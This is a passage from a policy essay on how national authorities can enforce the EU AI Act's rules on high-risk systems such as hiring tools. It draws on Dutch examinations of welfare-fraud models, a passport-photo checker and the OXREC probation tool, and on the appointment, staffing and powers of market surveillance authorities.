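The Act doesn't require interpretable models, but Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and the technical documentation must give reasons for the main design choices. An inspector could ask whether the provider tried a simpler model and how it compared with the one chosen. A provider that hadn't tried one would have a weak justification for its choice. This seems better than a ban on opaque models, because it puts the burden of proof on the provider and still allows opaque models where they clearly perform better.

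Hiring systems could also use a compromise in which a language model extracts facts from each CV, such as years of experience and licences held, and a readable formula turns them into a score. The language model, which is the opaque part, would then do only work that has right answers, so an inspector could count its mistakes. Recruiters could also see and correct the extracted facts. This approach would disadvantage applicants whose strengths don't fit the categories of facts extracted, such as a woman who ran a food bank for two years without a job title.

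## What inspections have required, and what authorities have

The high-risk rules don't apply to hiring tools until December 2027, so no authority has yet inspected one under them. But auditors, journalists and a justice inspectorate have examined algorithms that Dutch public bodies used or developed. These were not inspections under the AI Act, and most of the algorithms were far simpler than a language model, but the examinations are the best available evidence of what access an examiner needs to find a fault.

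### Nine government algorithms

In May 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported in *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* that three of the nine algorithms it reviewed met all the basic requirements and six did not. The auditors had picked algorithms that affect many people and seemed likely to go wrong, so the failure rate does not represent government algorithms in general.

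According to the full Dutch report, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the auditors worked through a list of questions on governance, data and models, privacy, and IT management, and scored the risk that remained under each. They also saw most of the models. Seven of the nine were technically simple, such as decision trees that apply the conditions for a benefit, and the auditors could explain in outline how the models worked.

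The auditors examined the models and confirmed that six of the organisations did not use nationality, or anything derived from it, in their calculations. They could not have confirmed this from policy documents alone. They also found that six organisations didn't know whether only authorised staff could open or change the algorithm.

The exception was a tool that checks passport photographs. The agency responsible had outsourced it under a contract with no clear terms about the algorithm, and could no longer check whether it worked as intended. The auditors couldn't find out which variables it used. They warned that it might reject photographs of people of some nationalities more often, but did not establish whether it did. Submitting a few thousand photographs of people of different origins could have answered that without access to the tool's internal workings.

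The same limit applies to the rest of the review. The auditors found that most organisations did not look for bias, but this does not show whether the algorithms treated anyone unfairly.

The choice of legal standard was also disputed. The auditors marked the police down for not assessing how their crime-prediction system affected data protection. In a written answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2022), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the government objected that the auditors had applied the GDPR, although a separate law governs police data. Inspection teams need people who can answer such legal objections as well as people who can read code.

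### Rotterdam's welfare-fraud model

Between 2017 and 2021 Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help decide which welfare recipients to investigate. The model turned 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, language skills and caseworkers' comments on their appearance, into a score between 0 and 1. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest scorers. In 2023 the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports published an analysis of the model.

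The journalists needed nearly two years to get the material. Rotterdam first released the code that trained the model, a list of the variables and their importance, and its own performance evaluations. Later it released the trained model. It withheld the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts of each variable instead, but the file with the charts turned out to contain the data too. None of the dozens of other cities they contacted gave them as much.

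To test the effect of sex, the journalists made two copies of the data, changed everyone's sex to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged by the model. People with poor Dutch were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch. When several characteristics were combined, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man.

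The documents alone would have revealed part of this. Rotterdam's own evaluation showed that the model was only 50% better than random selection at finding fraud, which was reason enough to question it. The list of variables showed that age mattered most, but not whether being young or being old counted against people. The journalists had to run the model to learn that it penalised the young.

That penalty was unreliable because the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. A chart of ages would probably have been enough to spot this.

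The code also contained a script for checking whether the model flagged some groups too often, but Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used it. A technical file that mentioned a built-in bias check would have been accurate but badly misleading. Annex IV requires signed test reports, which helps here because a provider that never ran a test would have to lie to produce a report of it.

The journalists had the model's internals, but their main experiment required only the list of inputs and the ability to submit data and read the scores. They couldn't tell whether the model wrongly suspected women more often than men, because they didn't have the record of who had broken the rules. An inspector under the AI Act would have a strong claim to that record, since it was part of the training data.

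### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam set out to avoid these faults. Its model picked out welfare applications for investigation using 15 inputs, none of which was sex, nationality or ethnic background. The city chose a type of model designed to be understandable to people. When Lighthouse Reports asked for documents and code in January 2023, the city supplied them at once.

Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists designed tests that the city ran on its own computers. The journalists received totals for eight demographic comparisons, and their analysis appeared in 2025. For the first version of the model, the totals for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were as follows:

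| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share wrongly flagged among people who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share wrongly flagged among people it flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the last because its flags against them were more often wrong. The city decided to equalise the second measure. It gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, and most of the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities disappeared.

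Then the city tried the corrected model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023. The bias came back in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, although it was meant to reduce them. The city shelved it that November.

An inspector who read the file in May 2023 would have found a readable model, a frank account of its bias, and test results showing that the city had largely fixed the problem. As far as anyone knows, all of this was accurate. Only results from real use exposed the fault. The journalists could not fully explain the reversal, even though the model was built to be explained, but the city was able to stop without an explanation.

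Because the journalists worked through the city, they had to trust its totals. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, though the journalists saw no sign of manipulation. An inspector could rely less on trust by watching the tests run, but she would still need the city to have kept the old data and code in working order.

### A probation tool with its formulas swapped

The most recent case comes from a public regulator, the Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate, which published its first investigation of algorithms, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, in February 2026. The inspectorate examined four tools that the probation service uses to estimate whether suspects and convicted people will reoffend. One tool, OXREC, calculates the risk from 13 characteristics, and staff use it whenever they advise prosecutors or judges.

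OXREC's formulas are public, and researchers had tested the tool on Dutch data. But when the Inspectorate obtained the program code, its version history and the design documents, it found that the probation service had installed the tool wrongly. The software swapped the formula for prisoners with the one for people who weren't in prison. It also used 0.512 instead of 0.571 as the parameter for drug problems. The version history showed these mistakes had been there since the service started using the tool in 2018.

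The Inspectorate then simulated the tool's output with and without the faults, which included differences between how the developers intended the tool to work and how the service used it. It estimated that without the faults, about 21% of cases would have fallen into another risk category, usually a higher one. For reoffending in general, the tool had underestimated the risk in 75% of the simulated cases, by 4.9 percentage points on average. The regulator's press release, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026), put the share of wrong assessments at about a quarter.

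The Inspectorate did not investigate how far these errors changed anyone's sentence. An official quoted by DutchNews.nl (2026) could not rule out that some people had left prison too early or received longer sentences, but thought it very unlikely. The probation service later paused the tool to repair it.

This is the clearest case for access to source code. A file that cited the published research would have described the right formulas, while the software used the wrong ones. Anyone allowed to enter a few invented offenders could also have found the mistake without the code, by calculating the correct risks by hand and comparing them with the tool's results. Apparently nobody did this for about seven years. Researchers did criticize OXREC in 2020, but for its use of postcodes, which they warned could lead to ethnic profiling.

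Whether the AI Act covers such a tool is also disputed. The Inspectorate considers OXREC a high-risk AI system to which the Act will apply from 2030. *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, by Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues, uses OXREC to examine where traditional statistics ends and AI begins. If a court ruled that OXREC was traditional statistics, an inspector could not use the Act's powers on it, however much harm it did.

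### The least access that would have worked

The examiners often had more access than they needed. The table gives the least that would probably have exposed each fault.

| Fault | Least access needed |
|---|---|
| The passport agency couldn't check its supplier's tool | The contract |
| Rotterdam's data included almost no young people | A summary of the training data |
| Rotterdam's model penalised poor Dutch | A list of inputs and the ability to run the model |
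| Amsterdam's corrected model reversed its bias | Results from real use, broken down by group |
| OXREC used the wrong formulas | The published formulas and a few test cases |

Nobody had to interpret the inside of a neural network to find these faults. That is encouraging for supervising scoring tools, but it is weak evidence that language models can be supervised the same way. Rotterdam's 315 inputs were a fixed list that the journalists could change one at a time, while a CV can contain almost anything. A hiring tool's supplier also has no published formula that an inspector could check by hand.

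The examinations also took a long time. The Inspectorate worked on the probation service from January to October 2025. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) counted 433 AI systems that 70 Dutch public organisations were using or had used. A single team that examined four systems every ten months would need 90 years to get through them. Most would not need such a thorough examination, and many won't be high-risk. But the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems and had entered only 5% in the public algorithm register, so a team would have little information to help it choose which ones to examine.

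### Which countries have appointed authorities

Member states had to appoint their authorities by 2 August 2025. Pinto (2025), in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, found that 13 of the 27 had not announced their choices a week before the deadline. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, reports that the European Commission's list of national contact points had entries for eight countries by March 2026. The Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* marked three of them, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, as awaiting a final national decision.

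The nonprofit Future of Life Institute keeps a fuller count, last updated on 17 June 2026. Nine countries had appointed both a market surveillance authority and the authority that designates notified bodies. Twelve had draft laws, announcements or only one of the two authorities. These included Germany, France, Spain and Poland, four of the EU's five most populous countries. The other six, Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece, had appointed neither.

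Even the count of nine may be too high, because it includes Denmark, where a 2025 law named three supervisors. On 6 August 2026, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) quoted the responsible ministry as saying that it was still appointing supervisors. A bill on supervision had lapsed when Denmark held an election in March. Most likely, the 2025 law covered only the parts of the Act that applied at the time. The chair of the Danish Data Ethics Council objected that someone who found an unlabelled deepfake had no real way to complain.

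A new authority must recruit staff and learn how to test systems before the rules on hiring tools begin, so a country that appoints one in late 2027 will meet the formal requirement but won't be ready to carry out inspections.

### Two thousand authorities

*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, gives a very different number, based on the Commission's published lists of authorities in each country.

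Both counts can be right because they measure different things. EU product law already required countries to have inspectors for toys, lifts and medical devices, and those inspectors now normally check the AI in those products too. They were on the lists before anyone wrote a national AI law. A country can therefore list dozens of authorities but have none that checks hiring tools.

The lists also cover 38 categories of product, including crystal glass and tobacco, whose inspectors may never encounter a high-risk AI system. Some entries are regional offices, such as the economic inspectorate of Madeira. CMS worries that 2,000 bodies will interpret the Act differently. A trade union with a complaint about a hiring tool more urgently needs to know whether any of those bodies has to answer it.

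### Staff and expertise

Article 70 requires national authorities to have adequate technical, financial and human resources. They need enough permanently available staff who between them have an in-depth understanding of seven subjects:

- AI technologies;
- data and data computing;
- personal data protection;
- cybersecurity;
- fundamental rights;
- health and safety risks;
- existing standards and legal requirements.

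The number of people this takes depends on how a country divides the work. The Future of Life Institute lists one market surveillance authority in Cyprus and 15 in Ireland. If each authority hired one specialist per subject, Cyprus would need seven people and Ireland 105. One person can cover several subjects, and Ireland planned a central AI office that could share its experts. But dividing supervision among many authorities makes it harder for each to employ somebody who has tested a language model.

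Member states' appointments of authorities are much easier to compare than the authorities' staff or budgets. Member states must report their authorities' resources to the Commission every two years and say whether those resources are adequate. The Commission passes the reports to the AI Board, but the Act doesn't require anyone to publish them, so an outsider may not learn how many technical staff an authority employs.

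The one widely reported staffing figure at EU level is 36 people, the size of the evaluation unit that would use the new powers over the most advanced general-purpose models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The unit is only part of the AI Office, which belongs to the Commission's digital department and can draw on that department's staff.

Thirty-six people is still a small number, roughly one for each model provider that received the Office's first requests for information. The Office must also supervise hiring tools that the model companies themselves sell, though these 36 people may not do that work.

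### Sharing experts and costs

The Act provides several ways to help an authority that can't do everything itself. Under Article 84, the Commission must designate at least one Union testing support structure for AI. These facilities test products at authorities' request, develop methods and give independent technical advice. An authority in a small country could ask one to design and run the comparison of CVs with and without career gaps, but the authority would still have to obtain the account or copy of the tool that the facility needs.

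Authorities can also call on the scientific panel, up to 60 independent experts whom the Commission selects. According to Pinto, it must include at least one and at most three nationals of each member state. The panel also advises the AI Office, and countries may have to pay for its help. It could tell an inspector whether a company's analysis of its model makes sense, but it is too small to staff the 27 national authorities.

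Joint investigations would suit a hiring tool that employers in several countries use. One authority could test the tool while others collected interview records from employers, giving a larger sample than any could gather alone. The Act provides for such investigations, coordinated by the AI Office, into categories of high-risk systems that present a serious risk in at least two member states. A small gap in interview rates may not look serious until authorities pool their data, so they might have to start by cooperating informally.

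The last problem is funding. The EU's law on product checks allows member states to let their authorities recover the full cost of cases in which they find a breach, including testing. Suppose the investigation of the hiring tool costs €60,000. The firm may have to pay that on top of any fine if it has broken the rules, but the authority bears the cost if the tool conforms. The authority also has to pay its staff and experts before it knows the result, so cost recovery can supplement its budget but not replace it.

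### Is capacity or access the tighter limit?

Those who think capacity is the main problem can point to OXREC, where the mistake lasted from 2018 until an inspectorate looked at the code, even though the formulas were public and the users were public bodies. They can also point to Denmark's supervisory gap, since a right to demand documents has no effect where nobody has the job of demanding them. CMS goes further, arguing that most authorities will find source code too difficult to interpret, so demanding it would almost never be proportionate or even feasible.

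CMS is probably right that most of the 2,000 bodies could not interpret the code of a complex system today. They have good reason to hire experts, but their lack of expertise is a poor argument against giving them the power to see code. The Inspectorate's staff found two swapped formulas and a wrong number, and a competent contractor could have done the same for an authority with no programmers.

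The opposite view is that skilled examiners fail mostly because companies and agencies deny them access. The journalists in Rotterdam had the skills, but they spent nearly two years obtaining the material and never got the outcome data they needed. The Court of Audit could not see which variables the passport tool used. The AI Act would have removed much of this difficulty for an inspector, because it entitles her to the provider's documentation and data sets without the provider's consent.

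For simple scoring tools, capacity seems to limit authorities more than their legal powers do. The law already gives them most of the powers they would need, and past cases show that a modest team can use them to find serious faults. For a hiring tool built on another company's language model, even an authority with excellent staff would depend on disputed rights to a test account and to the model's parameters, and on the AI Office for information about the model.

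The two limits also make each other worse. A firm that disputes a request can occupy an authority's few lawyers for months, and an authority with too few technical staff will struggle to explain why it needs the access. Hiring would help with both problems and doesn't require new EU legislation, so it is the sensible place to start, although it would not let inspectors examine model versions that developers have already deleted.
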